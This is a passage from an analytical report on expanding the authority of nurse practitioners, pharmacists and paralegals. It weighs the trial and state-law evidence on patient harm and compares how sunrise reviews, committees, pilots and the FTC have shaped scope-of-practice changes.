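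| Request | Risk if approved, compared with the original | 5% rule alone | With a 20% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% higher | Approve | Approve |
| Second | 10% higher | Approve | Approve |
| Third | 16% higher | Approve | Approve |
| Fourth | 22% higher | Approve | Refuse |
| Tenth | 63% higher | Approve | Refuse |

The reviewer's main mistake is to compare each request with the situation she has just approved and never look at the total. Sedimentation makes this mistake easy, because people have stopped thinking of the earlier steps as decisions. Compounding is only a small part of the problem, since ten steps that each added 5% of the *original* risk would still have raised it by 50%.

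A good argument for small steps is that they produce evidence. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that policymakers who change things a little at a time can learn from each change and correct mistakes before they become serious. The 5% in the example is only the reviewer's estimate. After three approvals, she might find that delegates make fewer errors than she expected and that the risk has not risen at all. She would then have a good reason to approve the fourth request, and a ceiling based on her first estimates would be too strict. A single large expansion could teach her the same thing, but it would harm more people if she were wrong.

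Widening authority in steps works only if someone measures the results of each step, any harm shows up before the next request, and the reviewer can take the authority back. Washington State let nurse practitioners prescribe a wider range of controlled drugs in 2001 and dropped the required agreement with a physician in 2006. The gap of more than four years left time to find out how the first step had gone, but someone still had to measure the results.

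Small steps also make small changes in harm, which are hard to detect. Suppose that 1% of cases go wrong and one step raises this to 1.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test, a reviewer would need roughly 640,000 cases from before the step and as many from after it. Ten such 5% increases would compound to a 63% rise, which would take only about 5,100 cases in each group to detect. A reviewer who compares each step only with the one before could therefore see no significant change ten times in a row while the risk rose by 63%. She would be far more likely to notice the rise if she compared every later result with records from before the first step.

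## Did wider authority harm patients or clients?

Researchers have mostly found little or no harm to patients when nurses did physicians' work in primary care, but the results are less favourable in emergency departments. Trials of pharmacist prescribing are encouraging but cover few conditions. Hardly anyone has checked the quality of advice from licensed paralegals.

People often use the same studies to answer three different questions:

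- Does the delegate do the work well under supervision?
- Does removing supervision change the results?
- Would the next widening of authority be safe?

A nurse who manages diabetes well with a physician in the next room may not manage it as well alone, and doing well in either setting does not show whether she should treat heart attacks. Many studies compare independent nurse practitioners with physicians. These studies help show how well nurse practitioners do alone, but they cannot show the effect of removing supervision because they include no supervised nurse practitioners.

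### Trials in primary care

One of the earliest trials took place in Burlington, Ontario, from July 1971 to July 1972. Spitzer, Sackett and colleagues (1990), in *A Classic Manuscript Reprinted in Celebration of 25 Years of Progress*, a reprint of their 1974 paper, describe randomly assigning the patients of two family physicians to either usual care or care mainly from nurse practitioners. Both groups had similar numbers of deaths, and the researchers found no differences in physical, social or emotional function. The quality of care also seemed similar when they checked how clinicians had handled a set of common conditions. The physicians lost money because payment rules limited what they could charge for the nurse practitioners' work.

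The Burlington trial mainly shows how nurse practitioners performed with physicians close by, because they worked inside a physicians' practice. Mary Mundinger of Columbia University and her colleagues tested nurse practitioners who had the same authority and responsibilities as the physicians they were compared with. Between 1995 and 1997, they recruited 1,316 adults who had no regular source of care and had just visited an emergency department or urgent care clinic. They randomly assigned 806 to a clinic with seven nurse practitioners and 510 to clinics with 17 physicians.

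After six months, the two groups reported similar health, and test results for patients with diabetes or asthma did not differ between them. Among patients with high blood pressure, the lower (diastolic) reading averaged 82 with nurse practitioners and 85 with physicians, a small difference in the nurse practitioners' favour. Patients rated physicians slightly higher on one of four measures of satisfaction. After a year, the two groups had used health services to a similar extent.

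In an editorial accompanying the study, the physician Harold Sox called the evidence that nurse practitioners and physicians were interchangeable "far from convincing", according to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000).

*Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined these two trials with 16 others. Nurses' patients probably had slightly better blood pressure and were probably slightly more satisfied than doctors' patients, and their other health results were probably similar. Nurses' consultations were probably longer. The reviewers could not tell how much training nurses needed to get these results, because the trials often described the nurses' qualifications poorly.

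Eight of the trials, with 36,529 patients, reported deaths. About 4.8 patients per 1,000 died under nurse-led care and 6.3 per 1,000 under doctor-led care. The uncertainty range was from 43% fewer deaths with nurses to 3% more, so the reviewers concluded only that nurse-led care might slightly reduce deaths or make little difference. This is still fairly reassuring, because a large increase in deaths would not fit the pooled figures well.

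The individual trials are weaker evidence. Laurant and colleagues judged Mundinger's to be the only one with a high risk of bias on more than one criterion. They also found a high risk of contamination in both the Burlington trial and Mundinger's: patients in one group may have received some of the other group's care, which would make the two kinds of care look more alike than they were. Many of the trials let nurses ask a doctor for advice, so the review is mainly evidence about how nurses perform under supervision, or at least with help available.

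Results in hospitals are similar. Cochrane's *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse instead* (2026) covers 82 studies with 28,041 participants. Replacing a doctor with a nurse probably made little or no difference to deaths, and may have made little or no difference to safety incidents such as medication errors. Some nurses worked independently and others under a doctor's supervision, and the reviewers found no difference in results by nurses' level of responsibility. This is some evidence that supervision matters little for the tasks in those trials, but it is indirect, because hospitals probably gave more responsibility to nurses they already trusted, and for tasks they already trusted nurses to do.

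### Emergency departments for veterans

The largest study with less favourable results comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Chan and Chen (2022) analyzed 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VA emergency departments in *The Productivity of Professions*, a working paper they revised in December 2025. The visits took place between January 2017 and January 2020, after the VA had given nurse practitioners full practice authority. The sample included 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians.

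Nurse practitioners' patients spent 120 minutes in the department on average, compared with 175 for physicians' patients, and cost less to treat. But they were also younger and had fewer chronic conditions, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Chan and Chen instead used the staff rota as a natural experiment, comparing veterans who came to the same department at similar times but when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty. Veterans were more likely to see a nurse practitioner when more were on duty, and departments set their rotas months ahead, for reasons unrelated to any one patient's health. Patients' age, illnesses and other characteristics hardly varied with the rota, which supports the method.

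On this comparison, being treated by a nurse practitioner instead of a physician:

- lengthened the visit by 11%, or about 18 minutes;
- raised its cost by 7%, or about $66;
- raised the rate of preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days by 0.25 percentage points, or 20% of the average rate.

The last figure means about one extra hospital stay for every 400 patients. Chan and Chen found no clear effect on deaths within 30 days. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 3.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 1.1 more.

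Nurse practitioners also ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often. They prescribed fewer opioids, where a wrong prescription can cause addiction, and more antibiotics, where a missed prescription can leave a dangerous infection untreated. Chan and Chen interpret this pattern as a sensible response by clinicians who are less sure of the diagnosis. The extra consultations are also somewhat reassuring about independent practice, because no rule required nurse practitioners to seek help.

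The cost difference was larger for difficult cases. Nurse practitioners raised costs by 7% for patients in the second-lowest quarter of complexity, 12% for those in the highest quarter, and 25% for patients with the most dangerous conditions, such as heart attacks and kidney failure. Among clinicians who had treated more patients with the same condition, the difference in visit length was about half as large, but the difference in preventable hospital stays did not shrink.

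The extra spending exceeded the savings on salaries. Chan and Chen estimate that giving nurse practitioners a quarter of the VA's emergency patients costs the VA a net $129 million a year, even though they earn half as much as physicians. If they treated only the least complex quarter of patients, the net cost would be about a fifth as much.

### Why the emergency results differ from the trials'

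The results differ at least partly because the studies covered different patients and tasks. The primary care trials mostly involved routine complaints and the follow-up of known conditions, and Laurant and colleagues excluded hospital emergency departments. Emergency clinicians often have to quickly diagnose a patient they have never met. Chan and Chen found smaller differences in simpler cases, so their results and those of the trials may both be right.

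The trials were also too small to detect a difference like the one in the VA. If 1.25% of physicians' patients and 1.5% of nurse practitioners' patients had a preventable hospital stay, a trial would need about 34,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mundinger's trial had 1,316 patients in total. A finding of "no significant difference" in a trial of that size does not rule out a difference that would matter across a health system.

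Chan and Chen's data cannot show whether the loss of supervision was to blame for the nurse practitioners' results, because every visit they studied took place after the VA had removed the supervision requirement. Supervised nurse practitioners might have had the same results. The departments also had to keep at least one physician on duty, so a nurse practitioner could usually find one to ask. Chan and Chen found no sign that nurse practitioners did better when more capable physicians were on duty.

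Chan and Chen cite a 2025 study by Currie and Zhang of VA primary care from 2005 to early 2017. It suggested that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who mostly worked under supervision at the time, may have performed no worse than physicians. Chan and Chen's less favorable results came from emergency care after supervision ended, so the difference could reflect the end of supervision, the different kind of care, or both.

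The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours full practice authority, describes another VA study of 806,434 patients whose primary care physician had left. The VA reassigned them to another physician or to a nurse practitioner. Costs and health results were similar, and the nurse practitioners' patients were hospitalised less often. Cato treats the reassignment as nearly random. Chan and Chen are more doubtful about the large studies of this kind, because healthier patients may still have ended up with nurse practitioners. In their own data, nurse practitioners looked better than physicians until the researchers accounted for this.

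### What happened when states removed supervision

The best way to study the effect of removing supervision is to compare states before and after they change the law. McMichael (2026) did this in *The Impact of Scope of Practice Laws on Healthcare*, a talk to the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, using hospital records from more than 20 states between 2010 and 2019. He counted admissions for seven conditions that good outpatient care can often keep under control, including diabetes, asthma and high blood pressure. He then compared the change in admissions in states that granted full practice authority with the change over the same period in states that did not.

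Admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure fell after states granted the authority. The effects on asthma and chronic lung disease were weaker, and the result for heart failure was too uncertain to show whether admissions rose or fell. The largest reductions were among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

McMichael also found that average hospital stays for diabetes and high blood pressure got longer. Better access to care could explain this, because if it keeps the mildest cases out of hospital, the patients who are still admitted will be sicker on average and stay longer. Longer stays could also mean that outpatient care had got worse and patients were arriving in poorer condition, but then admissions should have risen rather than fallen.

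These results do not contradict Chan and Chen's, because McMichael measured the effect on everyone in a state, including people who previously had trouble seeing any clinician. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people with diabetes see a physician, and 2% of them are admitted to hospital each year. The other 200 have no regular care, and 6% of them are admitted, which brings the total to 28 admissions. If a new law lets nurse practitioners take on those 200 and their admission rate falls to 2.5%, the total drops to 21. Wider authority can therefore improve a population's health even if the clinicians who gain it are somewhat less effective than physicians.

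The council that hosted the talk supports full practice authority and paid for the study. McMichael's related paper in the *Journal of Health Economics*, which the Cato Institute describes, found fewer avoidable admissions in 22 states over the same ten years. The data probably overlap heavily, so the paper adds less confirmation than it might seem.

An earlier study by McMichael, *Supply-Side Health Policy* (2023), reported a much larger benefit. He estimated that from 2005 to 2019, relaxing the laws on nurse practitioners prevented 12 deaths per 100,000 people from causes that health care can treat. In a state of five million people, that would be 600 deaths. Other researchers need to confirm an effect that large, because states that relax their laws may improve access to care in other ways at the same time.

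Fitzpatrick and colleagues found much less. They ended up with three states that had changed their laws abruptly: Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota. In their simplest analysis, primary care visits to nurse practitioners rose by 2.7 percentage points. The estimate fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for local conditions such as income and physician shortages. Total emergency visits did not change significantly, and the share of patients who could manage everyday activities well hardly changed. They nevertheless write in their summary that full practice authority "boosts access, utilization, and patient outcomes", which is more than these results support.

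The effects may be small partly because some laws, like Maryland's, had already stopped requiring much supervision. When a study finds no harm from a change in the law, supervision may have been unnecessary, or there may have been hardly any to remove. A finding of no harm in Maryland would therefore be weak evidence about what would happen in a state where physicians do review the work.

### Pharmacists

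In *Randomized Trial of the Effect of Pharmacist Prescribing on Improving Blood Pressure in the Community* (2015), Tsuyuki, Houle and colleagues tested pharmacist prescribing in Alberta on 248 patients whose blood pressure was above target. Pharmacists assessed one group, prescribed or adjusted their drugs and followed them up. The other group received written information, a card for recording their blood pressure, and usual care. After six months, the upper (systolic) reading had fallen by about 18 points in the pharmacists' group and 12 in the other. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 6.6 points, a reduction that would lower the risk of stroke if sustained.

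The pharmacists could prescribe on their own authority, so the trial is evidence about independent practice. But their patients also got more attention than patients in usual care, and some of the benefit may have come from the regular follow-up rather than the prescribing. To separate the two effects, a trial would need a third group whose pharmacists followed patients equally closely but had to ask a physician for each prescription.

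Victor, Lynch and colleagues reported more striking results in *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (2018). They enrolled 319 Black men with high blood pressure at 52 barbershops in the Los Angeles area. In some shops, pharmacists met the men and prescribed drugs under collaborative agreements with the men's doctors. In the others, barbers encouraged the men to see a doctor and change their habits. Systolic blood pressure fell by 27 points in the shops with pharmacists and by nine in the others. This shows how much a delegate can achieve under a collaborative agreement, particularly for people who rarely see a doctor.

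Both trials concerned high blood pressure, which pharmacists can measure with a cuff and treat by following well-established guidelines. Neither tested whether a pharmacist can tell a minor illness from a serious one, which is the skill that Idaho's wider prescribing law depends on. Idaho's low complaint and discipline rates are not a good measure of that skill either.

### Legal advice

Evidence about legal work depends even more on complaints. Utah's Office of Legal Services Innovation asked organizations in its sandbox to report signs of three kinds of harm: a client got a poor legal result, failed to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or bought an unnecessary service. There has been well under one complaint of harm for every thousand services.

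That would rule out a great deal of obvious harm, but clients may not recognize the harms that Utah was looking for. A tenant who never learns that he had a defence against eviction has no reason to complain that his adviser didn't mention it. Suppose 1% of services included seriously bad advice and one in 20 of the affected clients noticed and complained. For every 2,000 services, 20 clients would receive bad advice and the office would receive one complaint. A low complaint rate is therefore compatible with both good work and a fair amount of hidden harm. Lawyers' clients can also miss bad advice, so the rate would be more informative if compared with a similar figure for lawyers.

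The National Center for State Courts published a favourable preliminary report on Washington's legal technicians in 2017, based mainly on interviews. Solomon and Smith also interviewed clients, judges and lawyers. Clients can judge whether a technician was clear, prompt and affordable, but the judges' good opinion of the technicians is better evidence of quality because judges can notice badly prepared documents. However, judges see only the cases that reach court, and may not know what a client gave up beforehand. A full evaluation might have checked this, but the state supreme court halted it in 2020.

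Expert review of case files can find mistakes that clients miss. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) used this method to study publicly funded legal help in England and Wales, where non-lawyers may give most kinds of legal advice. Non-lawyers at advice agencies generally did better work than solicitors, and specialization seemed to matter more than professional status. This suggests that a narrow practice area could help paralegals do good work, but the English advisers worked in specialist organizations, while many licensed paralegals in the United States work alone.

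### Evidence about the next widening

The table shows what each comparison can establish.

| Evidence | Comparison | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Nurse practitioners in a physicians' practice, and physicians | Performance with physicians close by |
| Mundinger's trial | Independent nurse practitioners and physicians | Independent performance in primary care |
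| Laurant and colleagues | Nurses, often with a doctor available, and doctors | Mainly performance under supervision |
| Chan and Chen | Independent nurse practitioners and physicians | Independent performance in emergencies, and how it changes as cases get harder |
| McMichael; Fitzpatrick and colleagues | States that changed their laws and states that did not | The effect of removing required supervision |
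| Alberta blood-pressure trial | Independent pharmacist care and usual care | Independent performance with one condition |
| Barbershop trial | Pharmacists working under agreements, and encouragement from barbers | Performance under a collaborative agreement |
| Utah complaint rate | None | Whether clients noticed much harm |

All of this evidence concerns work that delegates were already doing, so it doesn't directly show whether the next expansion of authority would cause harm. Someone who had used the primary care trials to predict results in emergency departments would have expected no difference, and would probably have been wrong. The Department of Veterans Affairs was in roughly this position when it granted full practice authority in 2016. Its own report, *The quality of care provided by advanced practice nurses* (2014), had found little new evidence on advanced practice nurses working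 independently. The available studies, from primary and urgent care, showed no difference in health, deaths or hospital stays.

Chan and Chen's results by case complexity come closest to a forecast. They suggest that giving nurse practitioners harder emergency cases would increase the extra cost per patient much more than giving them more simple ones would. The results are only a guide, since the rota mostly affected who treated the healthier patients because departments tended to send the sickest to physicians anyway.

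A profession may also take on new kinds of work after a law changes, which would make older studies a poor guide. *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants* (McMichael, 2025) found little sign of a general move into specialist services after states relaxed their laws, though it found some evidence of such a move among nurse practitioners in rural areas. If that is right, results from primary care should remain relevant in most places after a change in the law. Most nurse practitioners in the Florida survey worked outside primary care, which is a reason for caution, but the survey did not show whether they had moved there because of the law.

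Average results for a profession can also hide large differences between its members. Chan and Chen estimate that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time. The difference in annual spending between a relatively good and a relatively poor performer in the same profession was about three times the average difference between the professions. A regulator could learn more about who is ready for harder cases from individual results than from job titles. The VA's emergency departments do not seem to have used individual results to assign cases, since within each profession the clinicians with better results were hardly more likely to get the difficult patients.

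## Which review bodies slowed the expansion, and which made it legitimate?

Most U.S. states can widen a profession's authority without a formal study of the evidence. The reviews that do take place are mostly advisory. Reviewers have delayed some expansions and attached conditions to others, and their reports have given legislators something to cite when they vote for a change. Unlike advisory reviewers, licensing boards and courts have the legal power to stop or reverse an expansion.

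### Sunrise reviews

A sunrise review is a formal study of a proposed new licence or wider scope before the legislature votes on it. *Too Many Licenses* (Sanchez, Pohl and Knepper, 2022) found laws providing for such reviews in 22 states. The process usually starts when an occupation's association files an application or a legislator introduces a bill. A state agency, an auditor or a committee of legislators then looks for evidence of harm, weighs costs and benefits, and considers whether something milder than a licence would protect the public. The reviewer usually makes a recommendation, which the legislature can ignore.

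In 13 of the 15 states whose laws Sanchez and her colleagues compared, people asking for regulation must supply information showing that the public needs it. A new licence restricts people who already do the work without one, so demanding proof of need protects them. But when the request is for a wider scope, which lets more people do a task, the same demand protects the professions that already control that task.

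Nebraska reviews both kinds of request, and is unusual in requiring three separate reviews of each. In 2025, nurse practitioners there asked for authority to use fluoroscopy, a form of X-ray that produces moving images. A technical committee, the State Board of Health and the interim director of the state's public health division all recommended approval. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Credentialing Review Final Report for Nurse Practitioners* (2025) shows how the director applied the six legal criteria:

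- the present scope serves the public inadequately;
- the change would benefit the public;
- it would create no significant new danger;
- nurse practitioners' current education prepares them for the work;
- suitable further training and tests of competence exist;
- the state can check their work and act if it is poor.

The director found that the request failed the fourth criterion and met the other five. She still recommended approval because nurse practitioners would need approved training and at least five procedures under direct supervision before using fluoroscopy on their own, which is a reasonable answer to a gap in education. Her reasons on the first two criteria were weaker. For both, she relied on an expectation that access to care would improve, especially in rural areas, but she didn't estimate in her report how many patients were going without care.

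The Institute for Justice's *Nebraska's Sunrise Reports Miss the Mark Despite Law Requiring Thorough Reviews* criticizes the state's earlier reports for lacking independent research. The three reviewers also do not necessarily check one another. According to BillTrack50, a Nebraska bill proposed removing language that had let the director disregard the other two reviewers' recommendations.

### Whether legislatures follow the advice

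Sanchez and her colleagues collected 494 reviews of proposed regulation from 1985 to 2017. About 80% did not recommend a new licence, and 54% recommended no new regulation. Legislatures eventually turned down 189 of the 273 licences that reviewers had not recommended. They enacted the other 84 an average of eight years after the review.

These figures probably overstate reviewers' influence in one respect, because many bills fail whether or not anyone reviews them, and some of the 189 refusals would have happened anyway. They probably also understate it, because the researchers recorded only whether each occupation had a licence in 2018. A review that delayed a licence for 20 years therefore counted as one the legislature had ignored. Virginia, for example, licensed massage therapists 21 years after its first review.

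The researchers work for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing and represents people who challenge it. One client, Mary Jackson, had spent decades teaching mothers to breastfeed when Georgia passed a law in 2016 that would have stopped her from working without a different certificate. Georgia's reviewers had recommended against the licence in 2013. The firm's interest is a reason to be cautious about its judgement of which reviews were rigorous, though it does not make its counts wrong.

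Even so, Colorado's reviewers recommended new licences in 8% of cases and Arizona's in 61%. A small office in Colorado spends at least ten months on each review and does its own research. When it studied dialysis technicians in 2006, its staff interviewed patients and technicians, checked complaints and visited clinics. Arizona's legislators held one or a few meetings and usually heard only the evidence that interested parties brought, which favours applicants when they supply most of it.

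Sanchez and her colleagues also argue that occupations improve their chances by trying again. Among occupations that came back for another review, reviewers recommended a new licence in 3% of the earlier reviews and 22% of the final ones. Colorado rejected regulation of respiratory therapists three times before recommending a licence. But an occupation that wins a recommendation the first time has little reason to return, so the 3% figure was bound to be low. Occupations that had only one review got a recommendation 21% of the time, almost the same as the 22% in the final reviews of those that came back.

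The study covered only new regulation, so these percentages don't show how often reviewers oppose a wider scope. Benton, Brenton and colleagues (2021), in *A Thematic Analysis of Existing Sunrise Provisions*, found 213 sunrise reports on health professions, 57 of which concerned changes to an existing scope. They note that little research has examined how sunrise reviews perform. No comparable count for scope changes seems to exist.

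Benton and his colleagues' account suggests that scope reviews are harder to do well. Arizona has four clear criteria for regulating a new occupation but no equivalent guidance for widening the scope of an existing one. Many reports use general words such as "appropriate" without a measurable standard. The exceptionally long reports tended to involve an established occupation trying to keep control of a task. In Washington State in 2016, for example, acupuncturists resisted physiotherapists' use of dry needling, which treats muscle pain with thin needles.

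### Rivals on the committee in Connecticut, and off it in Ontario

Connecticut includes rival professions in its reviews. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 11-209* (2011), a profession that wants a wider scope sends a written request to the health department by August 15, before the next year's legislative session. By November 1, the health commissioner appoints a committee for each request, with members from that profession and others the request would affect. The committee sends its findings and all the material it considered to the legislature's public health committee by February 1. Under the *2016 Connecticut General Statutes*, the review committee then dissolves.

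Opponents therefore have to state their objections before legislators start work on a bill. The committee cannot approve or refuse anything, so a rival profession cannot use its seat to block a change. Idaho's medical board could block changes because it had to agree to each act that nurse practitioners performed. The Connecticut General Assembly also allowed exemptions, including for requests that no other profession disputes. These save time, but agreement between professions doesn't guarantee that a change is safe for patients.

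One of these committees considered independent practice for nurse practitioners before the 2014 session. That year the legislature let them practise without a physician's agreement after three years and 2,000 hours of collaboration. The committee gave both sides a formal hearing, but the required hours look more like other states' political compromises.

Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* excluded from the Health Professions Regulatory Advisory Council anyone who was or had been a member of a regulated health profession's college, the body that licenses its members. The Act created the council to advise the health minister, who is responsible under the Act for regulating the professions in the public interest. The council worked on questions the minister referred to it. According to Hanulik's *Health Professions Regulatory Advisory Council*, the minister asked it in February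 2005 whether Ontario should regulate certain new professions, what their scopes should be, and which "controlled acts", the hazardous procedures that Ontario reserves for authorized professions, their members should be able to perform.

The council did hear from the professions. *The Review of the Regulated Health Professions Act* (London, 2005) reports that the council invited submissions, including from health workers' unions, when it reviewed the Act itself later that year. It reviewed nurse practitioners' scope in 2008, and in December 2009 Ontario passed a law that widened the scopes of nurse practitioners, pharmacists and several other professions.

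The members of Ontario's review body had no income at stake, but they relied on others for clinical knowledge. Connecticut's members had both the knowledge and a conflict of interest. A body like Connecticut's is more likely to identify practical problems with a proposal, but legislators could more easily trust a recommendation from one like Ontario's.

### Britain's Crown reviews

The British government already favoured nurse prescribing when it asked for advice. The 1986 Cumberlege report had recommended that community nurses prescribe from a limited list, according to the Public Health Agency's *Nurse prescribing*. Ministers set up an advisory group under June Crown, a physician, to settle the details. When the group's report came out on December 20, 1989, a health minister told Parliament that the government had supported the idea "on many occasions" (Hansard, 1989).

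The group recommended that district nurses and health visitors, who care for patients at home and in the community, be allowed to prescribe. They would prescribe from a "limited list of items" and change the dose or timing of other medicines only "within a set protocol", as quoted in the textbook *Independent and Supplementary Prescribing*. Parliament passed the necessary law in 1992, and pilots ran from 1994 to 1998. Hansard (1998) records that researchers from Liverpool and York published an evaluation in January 1997. The pilots ended 12 years after the Cumberlege recommendation, yet the list consisted mostly of products that patients could buy without a prescription. Family doctors could also veto nurse prescribing for their own patients, according to *Extending prescribing* (1999).

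The second Crown review covered prescribing by health professions in general. It proposed two tiers of prescriber (Diabetes on the Net). An independent prescriber would assess the patient and plan the treatment. A dependent prescriber could prescribe certain medicines, but only within an agreed plan and after an independent prescriber had made the diagnosis. The government published the report in March 1999 and asked for comments by June, but in February 2000 it was still "carefully considering" what to do (Hansard, 2000).

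British pharmacists first prescribed under the dependent tier. The Crown reviews slowed expansion more by recommending this narrow first version, which the government took years to introduce, than by opposing expansion. The reviews also gave ministers a principle for deciding who could prescribe, and ministers could apply it to other professions without starting again.

### A California pilot, from application to law

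California's Health Workforce Pilot Projects programme, created in 1972, can suspend the ordinary limits on a profession for a supervised trial before the legislature decides whether to widen its scope. The programme was partly a stopgap, because nurses were already doing work that state law did not authorize, according to *Dusting off an innovation state mechanism* (2011) from ANSIRH, a reproductive health research group at the University of California, San Francisco.

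A sponsor submits an application describing the training, the patients and the evaluation method. State officials check it and hold at least one public hearing. Once a pilot starts, the sponsor reports its results every quarter, and officials and representatives of the affected professions visit to interview the trainees and examine the data. Approval lasts a year at most, so the sponsor must keep renewing it.

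ANSIRH sponsored Pilot 171, which tested whether nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives and physician assistants could safely perform early aspiration (suction) abortions. State law allowed only physicians to perform them, although the other clinicians could already provide medication abortions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | ANSIRH's university applies |
| November 2005 | The state finds the application feasible and complete |
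| January and November 2006 | The state holds two public hearings |
| March 2007 | The state approves the pilot |
| August 2007 to August 2011 | Clinics enrol the patients in the main safety study |
| 2012 | A bill to let the trained clinicians continue dies in committee; another extends the pilot |
| January 2013 | The researchers publish the safety results |
| October 2013 | The governor signs a permanent law |
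| January 1, 2014 | The law takes effect |

Trainees needed at least a year's clinical experience and three months' experience with medication abortion or its equivalent. They had to perform at least 40 procedures, score 90% on a written exam and continue under direct supervision until an instructor judged them competent, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Bill Analysis* (2013).

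In the main study, Weitz, Taylor and colleagues (2013) compared 11,487 procedures at 22 clinics, about half by physicians and half by the newly trained clinicians. They used a noninferiority design, which tests whether a new option is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case two percentage points. Complications followed 1.8% of the new clinicians' procedures and 0.9% of the physicians'. A rough calculation from these figures, allowing for chance, gives a true difference of between about 0.4 and 1.3 points, so the new clinicians passed.

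Opponents pointed out that the new clinicians' complication rate was twice the physicians', while supporters called the two groups comparably safe. Both descriptions fit the data. The new clinicians had about nine more complications per 1,000 procedures, and 146 of the study's 152 complications were minor. But the margin for judging the groups comparable was generous, allowing a rate about three times the physicians'. Each group had three major complications, which is too few to rule out a large difference in serious harm.

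The comparison could also have been skewed in either direction. Clinicians who had just learned the procedure might improve with practice, and the study was not randomized, so the two groups' patients may have differed. ANSIRH sponsored the pilot, designed the training and evaluated the results. It acknowledged that state administrators had monitored pilots in place of independent experts because of a lack of money.

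Legislators had to decide before the pilot expired, because without a new law the clinicians would have had to stop doing work they had done for years. When the 2012 bill failed, legislators extended the pilot to January 1, 2014, which left time to publish the results. The Assembly then passed the permanent bill by 50 votes to 25. The new law, the California Legislature's *AB154* (2013), required protocols that specified the extent of a physician's supervision and kept the pilot's training standards in force until 2016. ANSIRH reports that nearly 50 clinicians had completed the training by the end of the pilot.

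Legislators later went further. In 2022, nurse practitioners and nurse-midwives gained authority to perform the procedure without a physician present, and physician assistants gained it from January 2024, according to KFF Health News' *California Pushes to Expand the Universe of Abortion Care Providers*. KFF Health News attributes the demand for more clinicians to abortion restrictions in other states. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *SB 385* described the latest change as building on the success of the 2013 law. But the pilot had tested clinicians who worked with supervising physicians, so its results supported the 2013 law better than the later changes to supervision.

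Pilots have often led to permanent change. ANSIRH reported that more than half of the 121 started since 1972 had produced a wider scope of practice. The Healthforce Center at UCSF, using a looser measure, found that more than 65% had affected policy. It also found that good results were not always enough to change policy. A sponsor needs money and patience to run a pilot for years, so successful pilots may come from organizations that would also have been good at lobbying.

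### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Who reviews | Who has to make the case | Evidence | Does approval expire? | Can the reviewer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sunrise review | Officials, auditors or legislators | Usually the applicants | From independent research to applicants' testimony | No | No |
| Connecticut committee | The requesting profession and those affected | The requesting profession | Written requests and members' material | No | No; the committee dissolves |
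| Ontario council | Appointees from outside the regulated professions | Depends on the minister's question | Submissions and the council's own study | No | No |
| Crown reviews | Advisers whom ministers chose | Ministers already backed nurse prescribing | Expert advice, then pilots for the first scheme | Only during the pilots | No |
| California pilot | State officials, with boards and professions advising | The sponsor | Results for actual patients | Yes, every year | Yes, until the legislature makes it permanent |

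California's review is the only one of the five that combines results from the new work with an automatic expiry date. The others mostly have to predict how delegates will perform from their training, evidence from other places or expert opinion. None of the five reviewers can withdraw the authority once a law has passed, even if later results are poor.

### The Institute of Medicine and the Federal Trade Commission

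Two national bodies with no power over state scope laws helped make independent practice respectable. The Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, released *The Future of Nursing* in October 2010. Its committee, chaired by former federal health secretary Donna Shalala, recommended that nurses practise to the full extent of their education and training, and urged states to remove laws that prevented this. It also asked Congress to change Medicare's rules and the federal competition authorities to look for state rules that limited competition without making patients safer.

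The report reviewed existing research and did not test independent practice itself, so its conclusions were only as strong as the available studies, which were mainly from primary care. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which had supported the report, then ran a national campaign with AARP, an organization for older Americans, to put the recommendations into effect. The American Medical Association objected that nurses have far less training than physicians.

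The report mainly helped by giving legislators a prestigious source outside the nursing profession. *Nurse Practitioners in California*, a presentation by HCAI, the state's health workforce department, still listed it first among supporters of full practice authority. The federal insurance reform of the same year also pushed states towards wider authority, so it is hard to say how many states the report persuaded.

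From 2011, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote to legislators in states including Florida, Texas, Kentucky and Connecticut about physician supervision of nurses. Their 2014 paper, *Competition and the Regulation of Advanced Practice Nurses*, argued that compulsory supervision lets one group of competitors control another's access to the market. A physician can refuse to sign a supervision agreement, or charge for signing it, and either may raise prices and reduce the supply of care. The staff advised states to keep a supervision requirement only if it addressed a real safety problem and was no stricter than necessary.

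The FTC staff's approach puts the burden of proof on those who want supervision, whereas Nebraska puts it on those who want to widen a scope of practice. When the evidence is thin, who has to prove the case can decide the result. The staff acknowledged that legislators had to judge safety. Legislators could also easily ignore the staff's letters. Connecticut ended its lifelong collaboration requirement the year after it received a letter, but Texas kept its requirement.

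### The North Carolina dental board

The FTC has more power over licensing boards. In the 1990s, dentists in North Carolina began selling teeth whitening, and by about 2003 salons and kiosks in shopping malls were offering it for less. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the non-dentists left the market.

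The Federal Trade Commission charged North Carolina's dental board with breaking federal competition law. State governments can restrict competition without breaking that law, and the board claimed the same immunity as a state agency. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3 in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015).

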